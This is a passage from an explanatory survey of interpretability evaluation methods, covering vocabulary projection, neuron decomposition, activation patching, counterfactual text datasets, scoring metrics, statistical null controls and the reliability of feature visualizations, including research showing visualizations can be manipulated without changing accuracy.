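Here *v* is the unit's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, *W* is the matrix that produces logits, and *w* contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. The largest numbers belong to the tokens that the unit would promote if nothing between it and the output changed its effect. This method, called vocabulary projection, requires no input text.

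Projection can reveal something that top-activating examples miss. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war in the output. Together, the feature's inputs and its effect on the output suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

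Projection only predicts a unit's effect, because later layers may change what the unit contributes. The same team therefore used a second method that intervenes in the model. They ran 32 random prompts while holding the unit at a high activation, and recorded which tokens' logits changed most on average. For both methods, a language model turned the resulting list of tokens into a description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary ones based on top-activating examples, testing inputs and outputs separately. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the team gave the model being studied three open-ended openings such as "I think" and amplified the unit at four strengths,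 producing 12 short texts. They did the same with two randomly chosen units. A judge model then read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Across thousands of units in four language models, descriptions based on activating examples did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the sources generally worked best on both. Even the better descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), and 45% to 50% of the time for units in MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also concede that the test is noisy. Still, it can tell a correct description from an incorrect one on the output side, which causal claims require, and it uses sentences as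 evidence.

Other work suggests that an explanation can do well on one of the two kinds of accuracy and poorly on the other. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a way to score an explanation by the effects of changing the unit. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, this score correlated negatively with several scores based on inputs.

Descriptions from the output side also led to inputs that dataset searches had missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which had never fired on the dataset used to examine them, and built prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token. The test was lenient, since the team tried 1,600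 prompts per feature and counted any activation as a success. But it shows that the features it activated had seemed dead only because the dataset lacked inputs that make them fire.

### Taking a neuron's weights apart

Vocabulary projection gives a muddled list of tokens when a neuron has several functions. Avrahamy and colleagues address this with ROTATE, a method that splits one neuron's weights into several directions, each with a cleaner list.

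It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens. A direction that promotes one token and leaves the other 99 alone has a kurtosis of about 98. One that raises half of them and lowers the other half by the same amount has a kurtosis of 1, and scores that follow a bell curve have 3. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons known to promote a single concept had unusually high kurtosis for their layer. ROTATE searches for a direction *v* near the neuron's weights *w* by minimizing

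−λ log(1 + kurtosis of *v*'s token scores) + 1 − cos(*v*, *w*)

The first part rewards a short, sharp list of tokens. The second penalizes directions that point away from the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. After finding a direction, the method masks the tokens that dominated it and searches again, 50 times for each set of weights. This produces a list of what the team calls vocabulary channels.

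The model has not yet processed any text, so text is a fairly independent test of the channels. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched its description and 40 that didn't. The descriptions drew on activating examples as well as weights. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer. The pass rate was 33% to 49% for sparse-autoencoder features chosen to match the same neurons, and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

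The team then removed channels from the weights. The neuron's activation fell toward zero on inputs that aligned best with the removed channel and hardly changed on others. The drop follows partly from the method, because the team had sorted the inputs by their alignment with each channel, so the lack of change on other inputs is more informative. On the output side, the team inserted the neuron's output weights into a prompt that had the model describe the vector in words. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its own tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with a wide spread.

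Finally, a judge compared pairs of descriptions for 150 neurons, deciding which better explained an activating example. On inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with Transluce's. On the strongest inputs, they nearly tied with descriptions that combined activating examples and ordinary vocabulary projection. This makes sense, because descriptions drawn from the top examples are based almost entirely on the neuron's strongest activations.

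An image classifier also has a final layer, and a researcher could project a unit onto its 1,000 categories. But a list like "burrito, guacamole, plate" gives much less information about a unit than a ranking of tens of thousands of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note, however, that their vocabulary-based methods may struggle with units that words don't describe naturally, such as those that track a token's position.

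### Swapping a name

The most serious difficulty with vision was changing one thing in an image without changing the rest. This is much easier in language. The standard example is the indirect-object task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary".

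Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer to "John". The original and changed sentences form a minimal pair. Each name is one token, so the sentences have the same length and their positions match one to one. Both sentences are also ordinary English, which avoids the problem with blurred photographs.

The pair allows activation patching, the copying experiment that researchers also run on images. First they run both sentences and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Say that this difference is 3 for the original sentence and −3 for the altered one. They then run the altered sentence again, but replace one head's activation with its value from the original run. If the difference rises to 1, that head has restored

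(1 − (−3)) ÷ (3 − (−3)) = 4 ÷ 6

or about 67% of the gap. Repeating this for each head produces a map of where the information about the names matters. These numbers are invented, but the measure is a common one.

Wang and colleagues used a related swap, replacing the names with three different ones so that no name repeated, and traced effects along particular paths between heads. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. When the team disabled every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of the original logit difference.

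Vocabulary projection provided a separate check on the name movers. If these heads copy names, then projecting their output onto the vocabulary when they attend to "Mary" should rank "Mary" near the top. The attended name ranked that high more than 95% of the time for the three main name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. This result could have contradicted the other evidence but agreed with it, and both kinds of evidence came in the form of words.

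Removing the name movers was less conclusive. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

### Rewritten restaurant reviews

Most concepts are harder to swap than a name. CEBaB, a collection published by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues in 2022, extends the idea to opinions about restaurants. They started with 2,299 real reviews and asked people to rewrite them so that one aspect changed: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. Other people then labeled the sentiment toward each aspect and gave the whole review a star rating. The collection contains about 15,000 texts.

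Suppose a review reads "Great pasta, but the service was slow", and a rewrite reads "Great pasta, and the service was quick". A model that predicts star ratings gives the first 3.1 stars and the second 4.2, so changing the service raised the model's prediction for this review by 1.1 stars. An explanation method that estimated the effect at 0.4 stars would be off by 0.7. The 1.1 comes only from the model's outputs on the two texts, so it doesn't depend on the explanation method being tested. CEBaB applies the same principle, but its measures compare the probabilities the model assigns to each rating.

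Rewriting a CEBaB review to change what it says about service is like removing a cartoon bird's beak in FunnyBirds. CEBaB has the large advantage that its reviews are real, so researchers can test a network without first training it on an artificial world. Like FunnyBirds, though, CEBaB can show that service affects the predicted rating but not which units carry the effect. To find those units, a researcher would have to combine the pairs of reviews with patching, which is harder when a rewrite adds or removes words because the two versions no longer line up token by token.

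Human rewriting is also slow and inexact. *LIBERTy* (2026), a successor, starts from an explicit causal model of how a text comes about. When a researcher changes one concept, everything that depends on it changes too, and a language model writes the new text. This makes the intended change exact, but whether the text reflects only that change now depends on the language model. *LIBERTy* covers disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence.

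### What the edits and test sentences miss

Editing a text can change more than the intended feature, just as paired photographs can differ in more than the feature being compared. Someone who turns a complaint about the food into praise may also write a longer and warmer review with rarer words. Any of these changes could move the predicted rating, and labels for food, service, ambiance and noise wouldn't show which one did.

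A program can measure some of these side effects exactly, such as length and word frequency, so a researcher can keep only pairs that match on them, or make a control edit that lengthens the review without changing any opinion. The English rewordings in Karne's translation study were a control of this kind. Tone is harder to measure because it requires raters or another model.

Even the name swap changes both which name is repeated and its position. In the original sentence, the repeated name is "John", the second name mentioned. After the swap, it is "Mary", the first. A head that responds to the swap may carry the name or its position. But "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name as the original and changes only its position. Wang and colleagues used a few more sentences of this kind to separate the two effects. They found that the heads which steer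 attention away from the repeated name convey both the name and its position, with position mattering more.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes this kind of ambiguity as a basic weakness of text. In "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", the word "Socrates" might matter to a model's answer because of its spelling, capital letter, status as a name, place as the subject of a premise or part in the argument. These reasons have little to do with one another. An image patch showing a dog's ear is also ambiguous, but its possible readings (the shape, the color, the texture, the ear) are few and closely related.

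A highlighted word such as "Socrates" is ambiguous, because the network may be responding to the name, the capital letter or the word's role in the argument. A researcher can test these readings separately by editing the text, for example by replacing "Socrates" with "Plato", removing the capital or breaking the logic of the argument. This takes longer, since each reading needs its own pair of original and edited texts, and somebody has to think of the reading first.

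That last requirement also limits test sentences. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that might fire on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only "don't", a language model asked for examples will write sentences with "don't stop". The unit will fire on all of them, so the explanation will pass even though "won't stop" was never tested.

Simulation scoring partly avoids this, because its excerpts come from a dataset rather than from the explanation. But random text rarely contains the missing cases. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Ten random 64-token excerpts would contain a total of 0.064 such tokens on average, so nearly every sample would contain none. Adding top-activating excerpts helps only if both triggers appear among them.

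A better remedy is to get candidates from the weights. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this for features of transcoders, which are sparse stand-ins for MLP layers. Its method, WeightLens, projects a feature's input weights onto the vocabulary and selects tokens with unusually high scores. It adds tokens inherited from strongly connected features in earlier layers, then runs each candidate through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. This method would have a fair chance of catching an explanation that missed "Los Angeles", because the candidates don't depend on anyone's guess about what the feature means. The check covers only the input side, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they cannot validate the tokens a feature promotes in the output in the same way.

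A program can search a language model's entire vocabulary because it is a finite list, and images have no equivalent. But a program can't search every context in the same way. WeightLens gives no stable description of a feature that depends on the surrounding words, as the neuron for the hypothetical "had" does. To find everything that activates that neuron, someone still has to write the right sentence or come across it in a dataset.

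## Why ground truth may not depend on modality

A wrong explanation can pass if researchers test a dog-head unit only on front views, or a "stop" neuron only on "don't stop", because they never try the inputs that would expose the error. On the third view, the same errors occur in both vision and language, and trust depends on the test's design, controls and answers known in advance, not on whether the test uses pictures or sentences.

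### One calculation for images and text

Much of the support for this view comes from NeuronEval, the framework behind the pet unit example. Oikarinen and colleagues used it to rewrite the evaluations from 19 studies of vision and language models in a common form. Each evaluation scores an explanation with a formula that compares two lists, each with one entry per input. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other records how well the explanation fits each input.

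For the six animal pictures, the pet unit's activations are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the list for the explanation "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives 3, the number of pictures that activate the unit and also fit the explanation. The three scores already given for this unit divide that number by different totals:

- Recall divides it by the number of activating pictures: 3 ÷ 3 = 1.
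- Precision divides it by the number of fitting pictures: 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5.
- Overlap divides it by the number of pictures in either group: 3 ÷ (3 + 6 − 3) = 0.5.

A language version of this example could replace the pictures with the tokens "Monday", "Friday", "Monday", "March", "noon" and "1998", and the pet unit with one that fires on the names of days. The explanation "Monday" would get exactly the same scores as "dog" did, and "words about time" would get the same scores as "animal".

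Written this way, methods that look different are closely related. Asking people whether an explanation fits the top-activating images measures recall, however careful the people are. *Network Dissection* measures overlap, with human masks as the second list. Simulation scoring measures correlation, with a language model supplying the second list. The methods differ in their formula, their dataset, who or what supplies the labels, and whether an entry stands for a pixel, a token or a whole input. Researchers can make any of these choices well or badly in either modality.

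The framework covers only response claims. Oikarinen and colleagues consider effects on the output equally important and say that omitting them may be the framework's most significant limitation.

### Two checks on the scores

A reliable score should fall when a correct explanation becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the positive labels from the correct list. The extra-labels test adds positive labels at random until their number doubles.

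Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 10 dog photographs in a collection of 10,000, and "dog" is the explanation:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two lists agree, hardly changes because almost every photograph has no dog in it and doesn't activate the unit. If the unit fired on half of the collection, accuracy would fall to 0.75 in the first test. Rarity causes most of the failures the team found. The scores work for common concepts but not for rare ones, and sparse-autoencoder features are designed to activate rarely.

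The team ran both tests on simulated units and on real ones in six vision settings and two language settings. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. Of the 18 scores, 5 passed clearly: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Two were borderline and 11 failed.

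A score that passes the tests is not necessarily good. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. Adding 1 to every activation of some bird-attribute units reduced cosine similarity's ability to pick out their correct explanations almost to zero, although the change makes no meaningful difference to the network.

Even correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues changed the sampling to 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs. Researchers often score explanations on such a mixture to save money, as Bills and colleagues did in their original work on simulation scoring. For the dog unit, doubling the labels adds a false label to about 1 in 1,000 photographs, so 25 random photographs contain 0.025 false labels on average. About 39 in 40 such samples would contain none, and the explanation would look as good as it did before the labels were doubled.

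On real units, the effect was much the same in both modalities. With ordinary random sampling, extra labels lowered the correlation for at least 99% of units in every setting. With the mixture, they lowered it for 45% to 51% of units in the ImageNet and scene classifiers, and for 48% and 51% in two sizes of GPT-2, about what chance would give. The exceptions were two sets of units for bird attributes, at 93% and 94%, probably because these attributes are common, each appearing in at least 5% of the photographs. The shortcut is still in use. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) graded explanations of language-model features on 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones.

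Generated inputs cause another problem in both modalities. If a researcher generates pictures of dogs and compares them with a general collection, the dogs already in the collection are unlabeled and get counted as not dogs. The same happens when a language model writes test sentences. The team suggests using generated inputs for precision and existing data for recall, then combining the two.

### Units whose function is known

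We already know the correct explanation for some units. The last layer of an image classifier has one unit per class, and the last layer of a language model has one per token. Oikarinen and colleagues used such units to test which scores can distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones.

With 1,000 units and 1,000 class names, there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. The team ranked all the pairs by score and measured how near the top the correct ones came, using a measure it calls meta-AUPRC. For each correct pair, this measure takes the share of correct pairs among all those ranked down to that point, then averages the shares. If there were only two correct pairs, ranked first and third, the shares would be 1 ÷ 1 and 2 ÷ 3, and the average would be 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores close to 0.

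Over ten settings, correlation did best, with an average of 0.88. The same correlation calculated on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs averaged only 0.66. The separate settings vary a great deal:

| Units | Source of labels | Correlation, all inputs | Correlation, top and random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | Dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet classes | Second model | 0.97 | 0.73 |
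| ImageNet classes and broader categories | Dataset | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet classes and broader categories | Second model | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Kinds of place | Dataset | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Kinds of place | Second model | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Bird attributes, inside a classifier | Dataset | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Bird attributes, added to a trained network | Described inconsistently | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Tokens, GPT-2 small | Text itself | 0.99 | 0.67 |
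| Tokens, GPT-2 XL | Text itself | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The eight vision settings average 0.85 for correlation on all inputs and the two language settings average nearly 1, but this doesn't show that language offers better ground truth. For output units with labels from the dataset, the modalities score about the same: vision scores 1.00 for object classes and 0.97 for places, and language scores 0.99 and 1.00. Using a second model's labels, which no language setting did, lowers the result for the same vision network from 0.94 to 0.70, a far larger difference than any between the modalities.

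The language settings were also easy because they covered only the 500 most common tokens, and their labels had no errors, since the text shows which token comes next. The bird units were harder. Those added to the trained network detected their attributes with about 90% accuracy, so even the correct explanation describes them imperfectly.

These numbers therefore don't support ranking the modalities, but they do show that label quality and the choice of inputs matter a lot. Oikarinen and colleagues add that output units may differ systematically from units deeper in a network, so the ranking of scores may not carry over to the units that most need explaining.

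### Testing against alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has this problem and a deeper one, and that researchers should treat interpretations as statistical claims and test them against explicit alternatives.

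Testing more units produces more chance matches. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers a dictionary of 32,000 features. Even if none of them had anything to do with a concept, a test with a 5% error rate would pick out about 1,600. The same problem arises in vision, where matching a layer of 512 units with the 1,198 concepts in *Network Dissection*'s collection takes more than 600,000 comparisons. To limit the expected share of false discoveries, the 2025 study creates an artificial counterpart for each feature, with similar statistics but no link of its own to the outcome, and accepts only features that clearly outperform their counterparts.

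Correcting for the number of comparisons doesn't help if the method would find a strong result in any network. For that, *Dead Salmons* proposes running the whole analysis again on randomized versions of the network and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If three match it, *p* is 4 ÷ 21, or 0.19, and the finding is not significant. The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did so significantly better than randomized copies.

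A low *p* rules out only the alternative that the researcher built. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests directions inside a language model against two such alternatives. Shuffling the labels shows whether the fitting procedure produces the effect by itself, while using a random direction with typical statistics shows whether any such direction would change the output. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) adds that researchers should independently test what follows from an interpretation. They also need positive controls, such as planted mechanisms, to show that their test can detect a real effect.

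The deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. *Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a network that has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

Suppose a researcher looks for the part of a network responsible for its output by switching off everything else. Part *A* alone gives the right output every time, and so does part *B* alone. The explanations "*A* does it", "*B* does it" and "both do it" then all have perfect scores. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both do it" but leaves *A* and *B* tied, and more data of the same kind would never break the tie.

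A different experiment can distinguish the explanations. If *X* is set to 0 and *A* is forced to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas anyone who believed that *B* alone was responsible would have predicted 0. Forcing *B* to 1 instead rules out *A* alone in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that both are responsible. The argument is the same whether *X* stands for a pixel or a word. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy, since other heads took over when researchers removed its name movers. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

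One objection is that better methods will fix these failures without statistical reform. *Dead Salmons* replies that many fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

### What a guarantee covers

Statistical theory can also limit how wrong an explanation is likely to be. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explaining a unit as machine learning in reverse, because it means finding a concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. Known results about learning from limited data therefore apply if the list of candidate concepts is finite and the test inputs are drawn independently at random from the inputs that the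 claim is about.

Their theorem limits the gap between the score that a researcher measures and the score on all possible inputs. When the score is accuracy, then with probability 1 − δ, the gap for every concept on the list is at most

*r* = √( log(2*C*/δ) ÷ 2*n* )

where *C* is the number of concepts and *n* the number of inputs. With 1,198 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.023. The concept that scores best on the sample can then be at most 2*r*, or 0.046, worse than the best concept on the list.

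But accuracy is one of the scores that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. For a unit that fires on 1 image in 1,000, an explanation that fits no images is 99.9% accurate, so a guarantee of being within 0.046 of the best accuracy is almost meaningless. Overlap is a better score, but its guarantee depends only on the images that activate the unit or fit the explanation. If only 50 of the 10,000 images do either, *r* rises to about 0.33, and the chosen concept's overlap could be 0.66 below the best. Yan and colleagues point out that rare concepts need more data, and they suggest collecting it until there are enough relevant inputs.

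Their second result concerns stability. They draw a new sample from the test images, with repeats allowed, choose the best concept again, and do this 100 times. They then collect the most frequently chosen concepts until these account for at least 95 of the runs. The theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept. If each run has a 1% chance of choosing wrongly and the set covers exactly 95 runs, the minimum is above 99%. If the chance is 5%, the minimum drops to 44%.

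This requires the right concept to be on the list and to beat every other concept by a known margin. For a real unit, researchers usually don't know whether the right concept is listed or how large the margin is. If a unit responds to rumpled cloth and the list offers only "bed", all 100 runs may return "bed". The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although they all use the same images.

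Yan and colleagues tested their methods only on vision models, but the mathematics works for text too. Stability varied widely even among vision models. *Network Dissection*'s most frequent answer came up in 91% of runs on average for a vision transformer, 79% for ResNet-50 and 28% for ConvNeXt.

### What researchers can afford

People who favor vision or language can accept all of this and still argue that modality determines which labels, edits and controls are feasible. If researchers can label every input in one study but only 50 in another, the two studies don't have equally good ground truth, even if they follow the same rules.

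Image labels can be expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fully checking one explanation of one vision unit, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. The study's raters were also wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would report it in about 1,300 images that don't contain it.

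Better design cut the cost of the whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720, or about $4 per explanation. The team used a second model to guess which images would be most informative, showed mainly those to raters, and weighted each answer to correct for the uneven selection. This took about a thirtieth as many labels, and a better way of combining the raters' answers gave a further fivefold saving. The weighting let the study concentrate on informative images without the bias that comes from mixing top-activating and random inputs.

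That supports the third view, but cost had already influenced how researchers test vision units. Most studies with human raters measured only recall, and Oikarinen and colleagues say cost is a main reason, since recall requires labels only for the activating images. Language researchers who rely on an expensive simulator save money by favoring top-activating text. Both ways of saving money make it harder to notice that an explanation is too broad.

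With text, that mistake is easy to expose. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a language-model feature whose published explanation was "web development instructions". Texts written to match that explanation didn't activate the feature at all. The feature responds to something much narrower, the programming language Dart, and texts about Dart activated it strongly.

Edits are easier to check in whichever modality allows the change to be made exactly, such as images for rotating a curve or sentences for replacing a name. The work that random controls require depends more on how the explanations are judged than on modality. *Dead Salmons* notes that several kinds of control need at most one run of the network, and that 20 controls are enough to reach the 0.05 threshold. A fixed collection of labeled images can be used for all 20 without further labeling. But if people have to judge a new explanation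 for each random network, they have 21 times as much judging to do.

Tests made for one modality can also be adapted to the other. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability measures for vision features don't correlate with one another. It instead adapted a score used for language models, and a user study confirmed that the adapted score reflects how people rate the explanations. The adapted version relies on captions, so what the captions leave out can affect the score.

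## Do synthesized images show what a vision unit responds to?

A synthesized image shows one input that strongly activates a vision unit, but researchers have often taken it to show what the unit responds to in photographs. The method is appealing because the image comes from the network itself, so it needs no labels and depends less on what photographers tend to include in a picture. If a unit detects dog collars, nearly all its top-activating photographs will show dogs, whereas an image made to activate the unit needs only the collar. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that set out the standard method, argues that optimization can separate what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies the cause.

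### Climbing the gradient

The computer starts with an image of random noise. It calculates the gradient, a list that gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. Then it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process, often for several hundred steps:

new image = old image + *η* × gradient of the activation

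Here *η* sets the size of the step. For example, an invented unit might take only two pixels as input, with brightnesses *p* and *q* between 0 and 1, and have an activation of 1 + 3*p* − *q*. Its gradient is always (3, −1), so the first pixel brightens until it reaches 1 and the second darkens until it reaches 0. The resulting image, a white pixel next to a black one, is the input that activates the unit most, but it doesn't show that the first pixel affects the activation three times as strongly as the second.

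In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and plain climbing goes wrong. The result is mostly noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* connects these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images that fool a network through changes that mean nothing to a person. To get a picture that people can recognize, researchers add a regularizer, a penalty or constraint that favors natural-looking images. In its simplest form, the computer searches for the image *x* with the highest value of

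activation(*x*) − *λ* × *R*(*x*)

where *R* measures how unnatural the image looks and *λ* sets how much that counts. Suppose one image activates the unit at 10 and has a penalty of 6, and another activates it at 7 and has a penalty of 1. With *λ* at 0.2, the totals are 8.8 and 6.8, and the first image wins. With *λ* at 1, they are 4 and 6, and the second wins. The unit is the same in both cases, so the different picture is entirely due to the researcher's choice of *λ*.

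### What the regularizer contributes

Regularizers also affect what the picture shows. Blurring the image at each step removes fine noise but also discourages sharp edges, which the unit may respond to. Shifting, rotating and resizing the image at random between steps favors patterns that survive such changes. The most realistic pictures come from searching only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. But if a unit responds to fur and the generator tends to draw whole dogs, the picture may show a whole dog, and a viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether the unit also responds to legs or the generator added them.

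In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured how much such choices reduce activation. They visualized class units (a classifier's output units) in a vision transformer called FlexiViT. With its usual random transformations, the standard method produced pictures with an average class score of 3.22. Without them, the score rose to 12.4, but the pictures looked less like photographs by both of the study's measures. The pictures researchers normally look at therefore activate the unit far less than others the same procedure can find.

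Synthesized images may activate a unit less strongly than photographs do. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared synthesized images for 90 inner units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. For the standard method, the chance that a synthesized image activated the unit more strongly than a photograph from that set averaged 0.31.

People also decide by eye when to stop optimizing an image. For one set of pictures in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used between 6 and 512 steps, choosing whichever result looked best. They note that no principled rule exists for when to stop.

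A single picture can also show only part of what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes an InceptionV1 unit whose picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then synthesized several images at once and added a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also add unrelated details to the images, such as eyes.

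### Changing the picture without changing the behavior

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant test images. They showed that this is possible by modifying InceptionV1 so that visualizing its last layer produced pictures of their choosing, such as the *Mona Lisa*, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 yield nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

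Both modifications work because the optimization's images differ recognizably from photographs at every step, from the initial noise to a final image that no camera would produce. A network can therefore treat synthesized images differently from photographs. The visualization then depends only on how the network treats synthesized images, while accuracy depends only on how it treats photographs.

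This shows that a network can behave normally while its visualizations mislead, but not that any network in ordinary use does so. The possibility matters most when the developer has a reason to hide something. Some researchers have proposed feature visualization as a tool for auditing models, but Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator who did not train the model can't rely on it. Later studies, such as *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), extended the manipulation to other models and newer visualization methods. Later work also showed that top-activating photographs can be manipulated.

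### A check on an unmodified network

Most networks have not been deliberately altered to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for the same split between synthesized images and photographs in an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualized class units, whose correct interpretations are known. If the network processes a synthesized cat the way it processes photographs of cats, the synthesized image should activate many of the same units in earlier layers, such as units for paws or fur.

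They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and compared activations layer by layer. For any two images, they ranked all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation). They then placed the result on a scale set by photographs:

similarity = (*v* − *d*) ÷ (*s* − *d*)

Here *v* is the average correlation between a visualization and photographs of its class, *s* is that between photographs of the same class, and *d* is that between photographs of different classes. If *s* were 0.30, *d* were 0.20 and *v* were 0.21, the similarity would be (0.21 − 0.20) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1. A synthesized cat scores 1 if the network processes it as much like a photographed cat as it does another photographed cat, and 0 if the network processes it no more like a photographed cat than it does a photographed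 pizza.

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The low scores extended to layers whose units respond to parts of objects, which is a problem because a picture of a cat ought to show those parts. Low scores in the earliest layers matter less, since a drawing can have different edges and colors from a photograph and still show a cat.

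Any unusual image might do as badly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this possibility with two more collections of photographs. One has the ImageNet classes but is different enough that standard networks lose 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on it. The other contains only objects outside those classes. In both, except in the last few layers, the network still represented photographs of the same class far more similarly than it represented visualizations and ImageNet photographs of the same class. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result. Visualizations may still fail because they are strange, but only if they are much stranger than the photographs in either collection.

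Differences in layout might also explain the gap. The ranking covers every channel at every position in the image, which comes to 802,816 numbers in the largest layer. Photographs tend to show one animal near the middle, while synthesized images often fill the frame with repeated fragments. A visualization could therefore score lower because it has the right paws and fur in the wrong places. A version of the check that ignored position would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

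The evidence also comes from one network, one visualization method and only the class units. The authors acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The evidence doesn't overturn the account of the curve detectors, which also rests on drawn curves, photographs and weights.

The check undermines the assumption that photographs activate the cat unit for the same reason the synthesized cat does, because they contain what that image contains. The synthesized cat does activate the unit. But if the network processes the two kinds of image differently for most of the network's depth, researchers need separate evidence that the reason is the same.

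A visualization could pass the check and still not show what a unit responds to. Suppose that all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and that a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization of realistic cows in a meadow would resemble the photographs at every layer, but a researcher who looked at it would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What the extremes leave open

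A better optimizer would not remove the problem. Even a perfect one finds only the input with the highest activation, or the lowest if the researcher runs it in reverse, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that these two inputs reveal very little about the rest. Two invented units, adapted from their proof, show why. Each takes a single number between 0 and 1 as its input:

| Input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
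|---|---|---|---|---|---|
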